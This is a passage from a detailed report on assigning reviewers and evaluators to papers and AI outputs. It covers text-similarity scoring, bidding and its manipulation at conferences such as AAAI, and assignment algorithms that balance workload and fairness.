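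Once trained, these models need only a title and abstract, so they work on a new submission that nobody has cited yet. But citations are an imperfect training signal for expertise, because people cite papers that are relevant to their own and regularly cite work in neighbouring fields that they could not review.

Raw scores from different methods are not comparable. In Amado Olivo and colleagues' data, the lowest SPECTER2 score for any pair was 0.75, while the highest TF-IDF score was 0.50. A minimum score of 0.6 would therefore accept every pair under SPECTER2 and none under TF-IDF.

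### Combining a reviewer's past papers

Most reviewers have written several papers, so the software has to combine those papers' similarities to a submission into one score. This step, called pooling, can reverse a ranking. Suppose reviewer A has three papers with similarities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, and reviewer B has three at 0.6. A ranks above B if the software takes the maximum, but below B if it takes the mean. Reviewer C has ten papers, three at 0.9 and seven at 0.1. Although C has more closely related papers than A, the maximum ties them and the mean ranks C slightly lower, at 0.34 against 0.37.

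| Reviewer | Highest similarity | Mean of all papers | Mean of the three highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.34 | 0.90 |

A ranks above B by highest similarity but below B by mean similarity. A may know the submission's exact subject, or may have been a minor co-author on a single paper outside their field. *RATE* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a retrieval specialist who co-authored one paper on graph learning and then ranks highly for every graph submission. The mean avoids this mistake but unfairly ranks C last for also having worked on other things, although C has written as much on the subject as A and B have written on anything. Averaging the three highest similarities gives the order most organisers would probably want. The Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs the main conferences on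 language technology, combines the three highest in its scoring software, according to Stelmakh and colleagues.

Software can also average the vectors of a reviewer's papers and compare the submission with the result. If every vector has length 1, this score equals the mean similarity divided by the length of the averaged vector. Papers on scattered subjects have vectors that point in different directions, so their average is short. Dividing by that short length raises the score, which partly compensates wide-ranging reviewers such as C.

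### How often the scores are wrong

Stelmakh and colleagues collected 477 self-ratings of expertise from 58 computer scientists, which can be used to count the software's mistakes. When the same person has rated two papers, the software should give the higher score to the one on which that person claimed more expertise. Guessing would be wrong half the time. In the easy cases, the person rated their expertise at 4 or more for one paper and 2 or less for the other. A rating of 2 or less means the person could not make a reliable overall judgement of the paper. In the hard cases, both ratings were 4 or more but not equal.

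In the 2025 journal version, Stelmakh and colleagues report error rates of 12% to 30% in easy cases and 36% to 43% in hard ones, depending on the method. SPECTER2 did best among the methods that use titles and abstracts. TF-IDF did about as well with full texts, and off-the-shelf language models did worse than the specialised methods.

TF-IDF does better with more text, though the evidence that full texts improve on abstracts is weak. Stelmakh and colleagues also computed a loss, which penalizes putting two papers in the wrong order more heavily when their ratings are further apart. The loss is 0 for a perfect method, 0.5 for one that gives every paper the same score and 1 for one that reverses every pair. TF-IDF's loss was 0.33 with titles alone, 0.27 with abstracts added and 0.24 with full texts. The 95% confidence interval for the improvement from adding full texts includes zero. Using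 more than a reviewer's eight most recent papers made no difference.

OpenReview's developers ran the same test on SPECTER2 and SciNCL combined. The combination was right in 91% of easy cases and 65% of hard ones, according to *openreview-expertise*. OpenReview's guide *How to Compute Affinity Scores Manually* now recommends this combination to conferences.

These error rates may be somewhat pessimistic, because Stelmakh and colleagues asked participants to include papers that the software might score wrongly. Still, a 35% error rate in hard cases means the score is much better at excluding unsuitable reviewers than at finding the best of several good ones. Organisers therefore have little reason to rely on a small difference between two high scores.

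### Finding experts on telescope proposals

Amado Olivo and colleagues tested the methods on a more realistic task, searching a whole pool of reviewers. At the European Southern Observatory, each team that applies for telescope time under this scheme names one member, usually its leader, to review other teams' proposals. The data covered 435 proposals and 379 reviewers, since some people represented more than one proposal. Each method ranked all 379 reviewers for every proposal. One method compared keywords, and the others compared the proposal's abstract with the reviewers' publications. The researchers treated the proposal's own designated reviewer as the expert the method should find.

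For the comparison with self-ratings, they used the ten reviewers whom the observatory had assigned to each proposal. A method earned 10 points for each self-described expert, 2 for each "intermediate" reviewer and none for each non-expert, with points near the top of its ranking counting more:

contribution = points ÷ log₂(position + 1)

Dividing the total by the best possible total gives a measure called NDCG, on which 1 is a perfect ranking.

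| Method | Designated reviewer in top 25 | Median position | NDCG on self-descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | 79.5% | 4 | 0.832 |
| General sentence embeddings | 71.0% | 7 | 0.827 |
| Keywords | 70.3% | 9 | 0.789 |
| SPECTER2 | 63.4% | 10 | 0.815 |
| GPT-4o mini | 51.5% | 24 | 0.811 |
| Topic model (LDA) | 50.3% | 24 | 0.798 |

A random ranking would put the designated reviewer in the top 25 for 6.6% of proposals, so every method's scores carried useful information. TF-IDF beat GPT-4o mini by 28 percentage points on this measure, but by only 0.021 on NDCG, where the two methods' 95% margins of error were 0.014 and 0.011.

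Authorship probably explains part of the difference. People who write a proposal tend to reuse the object names, instrument names and stock phrases of their own papers, and TF-IDF picks up this overlap. Another astronomer might be just as able to judge the proposal but use different terms. Amado Olivo and colleagues acknowledge that authorship may favour shared vocabulary over broader understanding. To test how much this matters, one could paraphrase the proposals before scoring them and measure how far TF-IDF's performance falls.

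However, NDCG would make almost any difference look small. If three of the ten reviewers are experts, four are intermediate and three are non-experts, a random order already averages about 0.71, which leaves only about 0.29 between chance and a perfect score. The observatory had also chosen those ten people by keyword matching, which presumably excluded most of the obviously unsuitable ones. The near-tie on self-descriptions is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4o mini is as good at finding experts, but it does show that the 28-point gap exaggerates the difference in judging expertise.

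The language model, GPT-4o mini, is also old. OpenAI released it in July 2024 as a small, cheap model. Amado Olivo and colleagues chose it because newer reasoning models did not let them fix the settings that make results repeatable. They say informal tests with the latest GPT models gave similar results, but they report no figures. Their scoring method may also have affected the results. GPT-4o mini scored each pair separately from 0 to 100, with a median of 45, an upper quartile of 75 and a maximum of 95. If its scores clustered on round numbers like these, many reviewers would have tied, and the order among them would be meaningless. Asking a model to rank a shortlist directly would avoid that problem.

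Price is another obstacle. One run over about 165,000 pairs cost $300 to $500. At that rate, scoring AAAI 2021's 70 million possible pairs would have cost roughly $130,000 to $210,000. Embeddings are far cheaper at this scale because the software processes each text once, then multiplies vectors to score each pair.

### Training a model to match papers and reviewers

Amado Olivo and colleagues conclude that traditional word statistics outperform neural and generative methods. In two other papers from 2026, a group at East China Normal University reports that models trained specifically to match reviewers outperform word statistics.

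Liu and colleagues built a dataset, LR-Bench, from AI papers from 2024 and 2025. They emailed researchers whose work resembled a given paper, asked them to read its title and abstract and rate their familiarity with it from 1 to 5, and collected 1,055 ratings. Their method, RATE, avoids pooling by building one profile for each reviewer. A language model extracts keywords from every paper the reviewer has published in the past two years, and the profile keeps duplicate keywords so that recurring subjects carry more weight.

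RATE then trains an embedding model to place suitable reviewers and papers close together. The language model writes the profiles, but the training examples come from BM25, another word-matching formula, so RATE learned from the kind of method it competes with. BM25 ranks the candidates for each paper. The top candidate becomes the positive example, and candidates with about a third or a tenth of the top score become negative ones.

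In *MERIT*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use a language model to supervise the training. They point out that a single similarity score treats all overlap as equally important. A paper that proposes a new optimisation algorithm and tests it on a standard benchmark will resemble the work of both optimisation experts and benchmark specialists, but only the optimisation experts can judge its main contribution.

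In MERIT, a language model first lists three to six kinds of expertise that a paper requires, based on its title, abstract and introduction. One or two are core criteria with a weight of 5, and the others have a weight of 3 or 4. A small model with 4 billion parameters then reads the paper and a reviewer's publications, identifies the expertise needed, cites evidence for or against each kind, and decides whether the reviewer is suitable. It can call the reviewer suitable only if it finds evidence for at least one core criterion and one other.

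A larger model judges this analysis and sets the reward for training:

reward = consistency × (weight of criteria addressed with evidence ÷ total weight)

If the criteria have weights of 5, 4 and 3 and the analysis properly addresses only those weighted 5 and 3, the reward is 8/12, or 0.67. Consistency is 1 if the decision follows from the evidence. Otherwise it is 0, and so is the reward, however thorough the analysis. After training on 7,485 pairs, the small model labelled another 26,870. Yang and colleagues used these labels to train an embedding model that needs less compute to search large pools.

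The small model judged suitability correctly on 71.6% of 610 test pairs from LR-Bench, up from 67.1% before training. The much larger DeepSeek-V3.2, given the same instructions, scored 69.5%. The sampling error on each figure is nearly 4 points, so the small model's lead over DeepSeek could be chance. Asking for expertise criteria before a decision also helped models that had no such training. When Yang and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-Plus only for a verdict, it accepted 96% of the suitable reviewers, but only about half of those it accepted were suitable.

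The next table shows the share of pairs that each method ordered correctly, averaged over the new dataset and the older one from Stelmakh and colleagues. The two papers used slightly different test sets and settings.

| Method | Liu and colleagues' tests | Yang and colleagues' tests |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, asked for a score | 60.4% | 60.6% |
| TF-IDF | 71.5% | 70.0% |
| SPECTER2 | 75.2% | 73.6% |
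| RATE | 77.4% | 76.9% |
| MERIT | not tested | 77.8% |

The trained models beat TF-IDF by 6 to 8 points. MERIT beats RATE by less than one point, and the same group designed both methods and one of the datasets. In a blind comparison of three-person shortlists for 100 papers, human judges preferred RATE's list to TF-IDF's in 42% of cases and TF-IDF's in 8%, with ties in the rest.

The telescope study's results differ less from those on AI papers than its conclusion suggests. In both settings, word matching was hard to beat and an untrained language model did poorly when asked for a score. SPECTER2 did worse than TF-IDF on telescope proposals but better on AI papers, possibly because the labels differed or because astronomy has a more standardised vocabulary.

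Some of the language models' weakness may again come from ties. When comparing two reviewers for the same paper, DeepSeek-V3.2 was right 50% of the time and Qwen3-Max 47%, slightly below chance. A pair does not count as correct if the model gives both reviewers the same score. Liu and colleagues' loss measure does not penalize ties, and on that measure both language models did better than TF-IDF on average. On the older dataset, they also ordered 77% to 78% of pairs correctly, compared with 72% for TF-IDF. Both models date from 2025, so these results are weak evidence of what the strongest current models could do.

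### What to compare when the item is an AI output

All of these tests used papers or proposals. A paper is a single text, but an AI output comes with a prompt, so applying these methods to AI outputs requires choosing whether to match evaluators to the prompt, the output, or both. The knowledge needed to check the output may not appear in either text.

Comparing evaluators with the prompt lets a developer choose the evaluator before the model has answered, and it prevents the model's wording from influencing who judges the answer. In the running example, the doctor's question is about an antibiotic for a small woman with kidney failure, so the software would find specialists in kidneys and infections. But Python doesn't appear in the question, so nobody who can check the function would rank highly.

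The answer does mention Python, but the programmer in the word-count example still scored only 0.31. Most of the answer's distinctive words are medical, even though a fault in the code could be just as dangerous as a fault in the medical reasoning. Matching on the answer has two further problems:

- If the answer is about the wrong thing, it will attract the wrong evaluators. A model that mistakes a kidney problem for a liver problem writes about livers, and a liver specialist may be slower to see that the whole premise is wrong.
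- Similarity cannot reflect what the answer leaves out. When the function lacks the dosing rule for underweight patients, the answer contains no words about underweight patients, so nothing draws in an evaluator who knows the rule.

Topical similarity can also pick the wrong person within the right field. A laboratory scientist's papers on how bacteria resist antibiotics in kidney patients share many words with the answer, but the scientist may never have calculated a dose. A hospital pharmacist who checks twenty such doses a day may have published nothing and so would have no score.

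A list of the skills needed to check the output seems the most promising basis for matching. For the antibiotic answer it might read:

1. Decide whether the Cockcroft-Gault equation and the chosen body weight suit this patient.
2. Decide whether the dose follows from the clearance for this drug and this infection.
3. Test whether the function converts creatinine units correctly.
4. Compare the function's rules for underweight, normal and overweight patients with clinical practice.

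MERIT is the closest existing model for this, but its rule for suitability would need to change. Suppose items 1 and 3 are the core criteria. A nephrologist who also knows about infections has one core skill and one other, so they would be suitable under MERIT's rule even though they can't test the code. That may be acceptable for a paper with several reviewers and a discussion afterwards. For an AI output with one or two evaluators, it would be safer to score every person on every skill and require the team to cover the whole list.

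The weak point is that whoever writes the list may leave something out. If a language model writes it and overlooks the unit conversion, the software will not look for anyone who can check that conversion. A developer could reduce this risk by having specialists write standard lists for common kinds of output, such as "dose calculation with code", and letting a model add items but not remove any.

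### What could replace publications

Many people who evaluate AI outputs have never published anything, and Liu and colleagues warn that RATE may be less reliable for people with few papers. Word matching can still work with short records. When Amado Olivo and colleagues limited each reviewer to at most 12 papers from the past two years, TF-IDF still put the designated reviewer in the top 25 for 72.0% of proposals, while the topic model fell to 39.5%. But developers can directly collect evidence of how well someone judges outputs, and publications are only a substitute for that evidence.

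The most useful record would list the outputs a person has already judged. Each entry would give the skill tested, the person's verdict and the correct verdict, which would come from a solved test case or a failure discovered later. For new evaluators, a developer could start with work that others have checked, such as a programmer's code reviews and the bugs that later turned up, or a pharmacist's corrections to prescriptions.

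Pooling would then combine past successes and failures, giving more weight to those that resemble the new item. One possible formula adapts the smoothing in the Toronto system:

estimated catch rate = (sum of similarities for faults caught + μ × starting rate) ÷ (sum of all similarities + μ)

Suppose an evaluator has seen four faulty outputs. They missed the one most similar to the new item (0.9) and caught the other three (0.8, 0.2 and 0.1). Their unweighted catch rate is 75%. With a starting rate of 70% and μ set to 2, the formula gives (1.1 + 1.4) ÷ (2.0 + 2), or 62.5%. The starting rate could come from a text-similarity score, and it would matter less as the evaluator's record grew. A developer would need a second estimate for how often the evaluator accepts sound outputs.

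Nobody appears to have tested this formula, and a lot depends on how it measures similarity. For a programmer checking units, the antibiotic function is more similar to an insulin calculator with a missing conversion than to a correct essay on antibiotics. Comparing the skills needed to evaluate the outputs should therefore work better than comparing their words.

Evaluators of AI outputs may judge hundreds of items a year, far more than a conference reviewer, so there could be enough data to learn each person's strengths separately. Charlin and Zemel fitted a separate regression for each reviewer to predict, from a paper's words, how the reviewer would rate their own expertise on it. They report that this worked well when a reviewer had rated many papers. If the regressions were fitted to verdicts checked against known answers instead of self-ratings, they would predict how well an evaluator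 judges an item rather than how expert the evaluator feels.

The same kind of record would work for model judges, which have no publications either. But it would go out of date faster, because when a developer replaces a judge with a newer version, the old version's catch rates may not apply to the new one.

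## Bids: evaluators' stated preferences

Text-similarity scores estimate expertise from what people have written, while bids let reviewers say which papers they would like to review or avoid. AAAI, NeurIPS and the medical-imaging conference MICCAI have used the same four options, from "not willing" to "eager".

AAAI (2026), in a letter to its members, describes bidding as a way to find reviewers with relevant expertise and genuine interest. An "eager" bid can mean that the reviewer finds the topic interesting, believes they can judge the paper well, or wants to influence the decision because a friend or rival wrote the paper. A strategic bid looks the same as an honest one. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (2026) calls bids "cheap talk", a term from game theory, because reviewers lose nothing by bidding falsely and the conference has no way to check their bids.

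MICCAI's *CMT Instructions for Reviewers* for 2026 tell reviewers to bid positively on every paper they have the expertise to review, and to mark "not willing" on those where they have only passing knowledge, "even if you find them very interesting". The bid is therefore a self-assessment of competence rather than interest, so a reviewer who understands a paper but doesn't want to review it can't honestly say so in a bid.

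### What bids add to text scores

*Tradeoffs in Preventing Manipulation in Paper Bidding for Reviewer Assignment* (Jecmen, Shah and colleagues, 2022) gives several reasons to keep bids. Reviewers know things about themselves that their publications don't show, such as a subject they have just started working on. Bids also let them correct the software when it underrates them. For instance, the programmer who scored only 0.31 on the antibiotic answer could bid on it because of the code.

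Another reason is that people may work harder on papers they chose. As evidence, Jecmen and colleagues cite a study by Cabanac and Preuss in which reviewers reported more confidence in their reviews of papers they had bid on. This is weak support, because confidence is a poor guide to accuracy and reviewers probably bid on the papers they already understood best.

Bids change who reviews what. Jecmen and colleagues quote the AAAI 2021 organisers' estimate that 77.4% of assignments went to reviewers who had bid "willing" or "eager", and that 79.3% of those matches might not have happened without the bid. Together, these figures imply that about 61% of all assignments may have depended on a bid. They don't show that bids improved the reviews. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies*, Saveski, Jecmen and colleagues (2023) estimate that giving text similarity more weight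 would have assigned papers to reviewers who reported more expertise.

### Missing bids and hasty ones

Many reviewers hardly bid. In *Design and Analysis of the NIPS 2016 Review Process*, Shah, Tabibian and colleagues (2017) counted the bids at a conference with 2,425 papers and 3,242 active reviewers. Half of the reviewers made 90% of the positive bids, and 1,201 made two or fewer, although most would have to review at least three papers. As a result, 816 papers, a third of the total, had at most five positive bids. Most papers needed six reviewers, so bids alone could not have filled the reviewer lists for these papers.

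A missing bid is also hard to interpret, because the reviewer may never have seen the paper. *A SUPER\* Algorithm to Optimize Paper Bidding in Peer Review* (2020) describes Cabanac and Preuss's finding, from 42 computer science conferences, that papers submitted later got fewer bids when the system listed papers in order of submission. If the system sorts by relevance instead, papers that are nobody's ideal match appear far down everyone's list and are the least likely to get bids, even though they most need a volunteer.

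Organisers can push bids towards neglected papers. *Mitigating Skewed Bidding for Conference Paper Assignment* (2023) reports a field experiment in which some reviewers saw "bidding points" beside each paper, with more points for papers in low demand, and had a total to reach. Some of them responded strongly, which reduced the number of missing bids and of papers without bidders. The order of the list had only a weak effect there. But bids made to collect points reveal less about a reviewer's interest or competence, so the extra bids are probably less informative than the earlier ones.

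Even a sincere bid is usually based on the title, subject areas and abstract, which may not mention the statistical method or proof that turns out to be the hard part. Likewise, an evaluator couldn't tell from the doctor's question about the antibiotic that a Python function is involved.

### From a bid to a score

Conference software has to combine the bid with the base score, which is the estimate of expertise from text and keywords. Saveski and colleagues give the formula for NeurIPS 2016 as:

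score = base × 2^bid

Shah and colleagues, who include the conference's organisers, describe it slightly differently, as a multiplier between 0.25 and 1. The two versions agree if the bid values run from −2 to 0, since 2^−2 is 0.25. The most eager bid then counts four times as much as the most reluctant one.

AAAI 2021 used an exponent instead:

score = base^e

where e is 20 for "not willing", 1 for no bid, 0.67 for "in a pinch", 0.4 for "willing" and 0.25 for "eager". Base scores lie between 0 and 1, so an exponent below 1 raises them and an exponent above 1 lowers them. A base of 0.5 with an eager bid becomes 0.5^0.25, or 0.84. Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness in Paper–Reviewer Assignment for AAAI 2026*, report that AAAI still uses the same exponents.

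| Base score | Not willing | No bid | In a pinch | Willing | Eager |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

Leyton-Brown and colleagues chose exponents instead of adding a constant so that reviewers could not use bids to get papers "for which they were manifestly unqualified". The table doesn't support this. An eager reviewer with a base score of 0.05 gets 0.47, almost the same as a non-bidder at 0.5. On the scale AAAI used to calibrate its scores, 0 was a bad match and 0.5 an "in a pinch" match, so the bid raises an unsuitable reviewer almost to the level of a barely acceptable one.

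Adding a constant would have been stricter in this case. A bonus of 0.34 would also raise 0.5 to 0.84, but it would raise 0.05 only to 0.39. The exponent is stricter only for base scores below about 0.016, including zero, which no exponent can raise. Some bad matches would have scored exactly zero because AAAI's calibration cut off negative values.

AAAI 2021 also excluded pairs scoring below 0.15, but it applied this limit after adjusting scores for bids. An eager bid raises any base score above 0.15^4, or about 0.0005, over the limit, so the limit excludes almost nobody who bids eagerly. A minimum base score would do what the organisers wanted.

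The NeurIPS formula handles the same case better. A reviewer with a base score of 0.05 and the best possible bid still gets only 0.05, less than the 0.125 given to a reviewer with a base score of 0.5 and the worst possible bid. But refusals carry less weight. A reviewer with a base score of 0.9 who refuses a paper still gets 0.225, ahead of an eager reviewer who gets 0.2.

Competition among bidders protected most AAAI papers from unqualified reviewers. In 2021, the median paper had 43 positive bidders who scored at least 0.15, and the exponent doesn't change how reviewers with the same bid rank by expertise. The risk is greatest for papers with few bids, where a keen but unqualified reviewer may have no strong competitor.

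### How AAAI filtered suspicious bids

Because bids had so much influence, Leyton-Brown and colleagues looked for patterns that might be attempts to obtain a particular paper. These were the rules for ordinary reviewers:

| Pattern | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Too few positive bids | Fewer than 9, with "in a pinch" counting as half | Discard all the reviewer's bids |
| Very few strong bids | Fewer than 4 "eager" bids, then fewer than 4 "willing" bids | Lower those bids by one level |
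| A flood of refusals | More than 6 "not willing" bids for every "willing" or "eager" one | Discard the "not willing" bids |
| Concentration on one author | At least 40% of "willing" and "eager" bids on one person's papers | Discard all the reviewer's bids |
| Reciprocal bids | At least 60% of two people's combined "willing" and "eager" bids on each other's papers | Discard all the reviewer's bids |

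The first three rules address reviewers who try to get assigned a particular paper. Bidding only on that paper is effectively a request for it. Refusing every other paper has the same effect, because an exponent of 20 removes nearly all the alternatives. The last two rules are meant to detect collusion rings, groups whose members arrange to review one another's work favourably.

Honest reviewers will break these rules too. In a small field, one productive author may have written 40% of the papers that a reviewer can judge. The organisers accepted such false positives because they did little harm. The median paper had 1,446 reviewers above the 0.15 limit, so losing one person's bids rarely mattered. A flagged reviewer also stayed in the pool with their base scores, and nobody had to accuse them of anything. A conference with three experts per topic could not accept false positives so readily.

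The organisers also examined bids by hand and found that the rules had already removed every bid they considered a problem. This suggests that the rules catch obvious cases, but nobody had a list of actual colluders to compare with. Two colluders with one paper each could pass easily. If each bids positively on the other's paper and eight more, only 2 of their 18 bids (11%) are reciprocal.

Jecmen and colleagues note that a manipulator can meet a minimum-bid rule by bidding on papers far from their expertise, which they are unlikely to be assigned. AAAI's exponents make this riskier, because an eager bid raises a poor match's score so much that the manipulator might have to review the paper.

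### Conferences without bidding

CVPR, a computer vision conference, and ACL Rolling Review, which handles reviewing for the main language-technology conferences, both removed bidding over concerns about manipulation, according to *Vulnerability of Text-Matching in ML/AI Conference Reviewer Assignments to Collusions* (Hsieh, Raghunathan and Shah, 2024).

Their current procedures rely on senior committee members instead. CVPR's 2026 guidelines list no bidding step. Area chairs suggest several reviewers for each paper using matching software, and an optimisation program makes the assignment. At ACL Rolling Review, software proposes reviewers and area chairs check and refine the list. These procedures replace the reviewer's private knowledge with the area chair's and take up area chairs' time. Manipulation is still possible because text scores can also be gamed.

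AAAI and MICCAI still let reviewers bid on papers. Cui and colleagues found that more than half of the 16,010 AAAI 2026 reviewers who made at least one positive bid received only papers they had bid on. After reports of coordinated bidding for the 2027 conference, AAAI announced that its main assignment rounds would no longer let two people who bid on each other's papers review each other's work.

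### When evaluators of AI outputs choose their own work

People who evaluate AI outputs rarely bid, but many have some choice over what they evaluate. Crowd-work platforms commonly let people browse tasks and see the pay before accepting. Volunteers in public arenas decide what to ask and whether to vote, and annotation software often has a skip button. Like bids, these choices reflect a mix of interest, competence and strategy, but pay can also affect them.

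Ease matters most when evaluators are paid per item. Suppose a platform pays $5 per verdict, and an easy output takes 5 minutes to judge while a hard one takes 30. An evaluator earns $60 an hour on easy outputs and $10 on hard ones, so skipping the hard ones makes sense even for someone who could judge them well.

This can distort the results as well as the workload. Suppose a model answers equal numbers of easy and hard questions, and gets 95% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones right. Its true accuracy is 77.5%. If evaluators skip half of the hard answers and judge the rest perfectly, the measured accuracy is 83.3%, almost 6 points too high.

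Strong opinions can have a similar effect on contested topics. In a pool of 1,000 evaluators, 100 might feel strongly about a political question. If each of them accepts 80% of the relevant items and each of the other 900 accepts 10%, those 100 supply 47% of the verdicts.

These figures are invented, and conference data are only a partial guide to the real ones. The experiment with bidding points suggests that incentives change what some people choose, and the 42 conferences suggest that the order of a list can matter. But reviewers are unpaid and know they will have to review something, whereas a crowd worker can leave. A developer could measure self-selection directly by giving a random sample of outputs to evaluators who cannot skip any, and comparing the verdicts with those on freely chosen outputs. Recording which items each person saw would also help distinguish skipped items from unseen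 ones.

### Declining without requesting

One compromise is to let evaluators decline outputs they don't feel qualified to judge, but not request any. In AAAI's formula, this would mean keeping the exponent of 20 for "not willing" and setting all the others to 1. Similarly, CVPR reviewers cannot bid, but they should contact the area chair if they don't feel comfortable reviewing a paper.

The main argument for the rule is that refusals are harder to exploit than requests. Someone who wants to approve a particular output can ask for it under a bidding system, but under this rule they have to wait to be assigned it. The developer still learns about evaluators' limits from the evaluators themselves, who are a better source than any similarity score. For example, a clinician knows whether they can read Python.

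The protection disappears if evaluators can refuse as many outputs as they like and get a replacement each time. An evaluator who receives 20 outputs drawn at random from 1,000 has a 2% chance of getting a particular one. If they can keep declining until they have seen 200, the chance rises to 20%. AAAI's filter for large numbers of "not willing" bids addressed the same trick, and a developer would need a similar cap on refusals.

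A ban on requests also loses useful information. The software may never offer the antibiotic answer to the hospital pharmacist who has no publications. The best remedy is probably to let people claim skills instead of items. The pharmacist could register for "dosing in kidney failure" and take a test on solved cases. The software would then choose among everyone who had passed. This would keep most of the information an honest bid adds without letting anyone pick a particular output.

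A harder objection to answer is that declining depends on people recognising their limits. Overconfident evaluators will keep outputs they should refuse, and cautious ones may refuse outputs they could judge. Pay can help with cautious evaluators and with people who knowingly guess. Suppose a developer pays $10 for a correct verdict on a test item, nothing for a wrong one and $7 for declining. Judging then pays better on average only if the evaluator has more than a 70% chance of being right. A guess on an accept-or-reject question earns $5 on average, so declining is better for anyone who has no idea. The developer would have to limit paid refusals, and the scheme doesn't help with evaluators who are sincerely sure of a wrong answer.

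The rule seems a sensible default for AI outputs if evaluators can decline part of one. The clinician should be able to judge the dose and pass the function to a programmer. When everyone declines the same part, the developer should record it as unjudged and look for a new evaluator, because dropping it from the results would hide the parts that nobody could check.

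## From scores to assignments: workload, coverage and fairness

A score for every pair of evaluator and item does not determine who should judge what. The best nephrologist in the pool may be the top match for fifty outputs but have time for only three. Conference software therefore assigns all the papers at once instead of finding the best reviewer for each paper in turn.

### The assignment problem

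Let s(r, p) be the score of reviewer r on paper p, and let x(r, p) be 1 if r reviews p and 0 if not. Saveski and colleagues write the standard problem as a linear program, in which the objective and all the limits are weighted sums of the unknowns:

maximise the sum of s(r, p) × x(r, p) over all pairs

subject to these limits:

- For every paper, the x values add up to the coverage.
- For every reviewer, the x values add up to no more than the load limit.
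- If r has a conflict of interest with p, x(r, p) is 0.
- Every x(r, p) lies between 0 and 1.

The last line permits fractions, although no conference can assign 0.4 of a reviewer. Insisting on whole numbers usually makes such problems much harder to solve. Here the software can leave that requirement out and still get a whole-number answer, for a reason that a small case makes clear. Suppose two evaluators must judge one output each:

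| | Output 1 | Output 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator A | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Evaluator B | 0.7 | 0.1 |

Assigning the best pair first gives output 1 to A and leaves output 2 for B, for a total score of 1.0. Swapping the outputs lowers A's score by 0.1 and raises B's by 0.6, so the total rises to 1.5. If each evaluator took half of each output, the total would be 1.25, midway between the two. Every fractional assignment is a weighted average of the two whole-number assignments, so its total can't exceed 1.5.

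The same holds for thousands of papers. If a solution splits one place on a paper between two reviewers, the software can shift a little of the share from one to the other and adjust their other split papers to compensate. At least one direction of shift doesn't lower the total, so the software can keep going that way until a share reaches 0 or 1, then repeat the process until no fractions remain. Charlin and colleagues explain that this works because the table of constraints is "totally unimodular", meaning that every square block of it has a determinant of 0, 1 or −1. Adding minimum workloads preserves this property, but many other useful rules break it.

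Adding up scores also assumes that a point is worth the same anywhere on the scale. Charlin and colleagues worked with ratings from 0 to 3, where 1 means "can review if necessary" and 2 means "qualified". On that scale, a 3 and a 1 add up to as much as two 2s, though most organisers would prefer two qualified reviewers. Converting the ratings to 0.001, 0.095, 0.90 and 1.0 fixes this, because two 2s then total 1.80, while a 3 and a 1 total 1.095. The assignment problem is no harder to solve, because only the scores have changed. In their tests on NeurIPS data, the conversion alone made little difference when few ratings were known. It helped more when they also used the converted values to train the model that predicted missing ratings.

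### Total quality and the worst-off item

The best total can still treat one item badly. Change the scores in the small example:

| | Output 1 | Output 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator A | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Evaluator B | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Assigning A to output 1 gives the highest total match score, 1.1, but leaves output 2 with an evaluator whose match score is 0.1. The other assignment totals 1.0 and gives each output an evaluator with a match score of 0.5. A max-min objective chooses the second assignment because it maximizes the lowest score among the outputs.

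Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2018), in *PeerReview4All*, apply this objective to conferences. They add up the scores of each paper's reviewers and try to maximise the lowest of these sums. Finding the exact answer is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly, even with two reviewers per paper and only three possible scores. Their algorithm finds an approximate answer. With three reviewers per paper, it works like this:

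1. Permit pairs one at a time, highest score first, until every paper can have one reviewer from the permitted pairs within the load limits. Then fill the other two places in the same way.
2. Start again, but require two reviewers per paper at the beginning, and then three.
3. Of the three resulting assignments, keep the one whose worst-off paper has the highest sum.
4. Fix the reviewers of that paper and repeat the procedure for the rest.

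The separate starts matter for unusual papers. If a paper has only one real expert, requiring three reviewers from the beginning forces the software to allow poor matches before it has assigned the expert.

The algorithm guarantees the worst-off paper at least 1/k of the best achievable sum, where k is the number of reviewers per paper. It is therefore exact with one reviewer per paper, but with three the guarantee falls to a third. It usually does much better. On a reconstruction of data from the 2018 ICLR machine-learning conference, with 911 papers, it lowered the average by 2% and raised the lowest sum from 0.12 to 0.15, which was at least 98% of the best possible.

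A fairer assignment is not necessarily more accurate, so Stelmakh and colleagues also ran a test with known answers. They asked 80 crowd workers to identify 60 national flags from six regions. Each worker's share of correct answers on eight flags from a region served as their score for that region's other flags. The team then repeatedly assigned three workers to each of the 12 remaining flags and took a majority vote.

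| Assignment | Wrong final answers |
|---|---|
| Random | 39.4% |
| Best total | 11.3% |
| Exact max-min | 11.0% |
| PeerReview4All | 10.5% |

This experiment is closer to judging AI outputs than most conference studies, because the scores came from solved test items. Using the scores at all reduced error by about 28 percentage points, while the choice of objective changed it by less than one point. All 1,000 repetitions reused the same workers' answers, so the last three methods might rank differently with other workers. Stelmakh and colleagues expect a larger benefit at conferences, where expertise varies more.

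Exact max-min did slightly worse than the approximation because it stops optimising once the worst-off item has its evaluators. In one simulation with 100 papers, both methods gave the worst-off paper the same quality, but the exact method's total score was 175 and PeerReview4All's was 309. A developer who adopts a max-min rule should therefore also specify what the software optimises next.

### A minimum for every paper

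In *Paper Matching with Local Fairness Constraints*, Kobren, Saha and McCallum (2019) still maximize the total score, but they require each paper's reviewers to have a combined score of at least T. This local fairness constraint makes the problem NP-hard, so they offer two algorithms.

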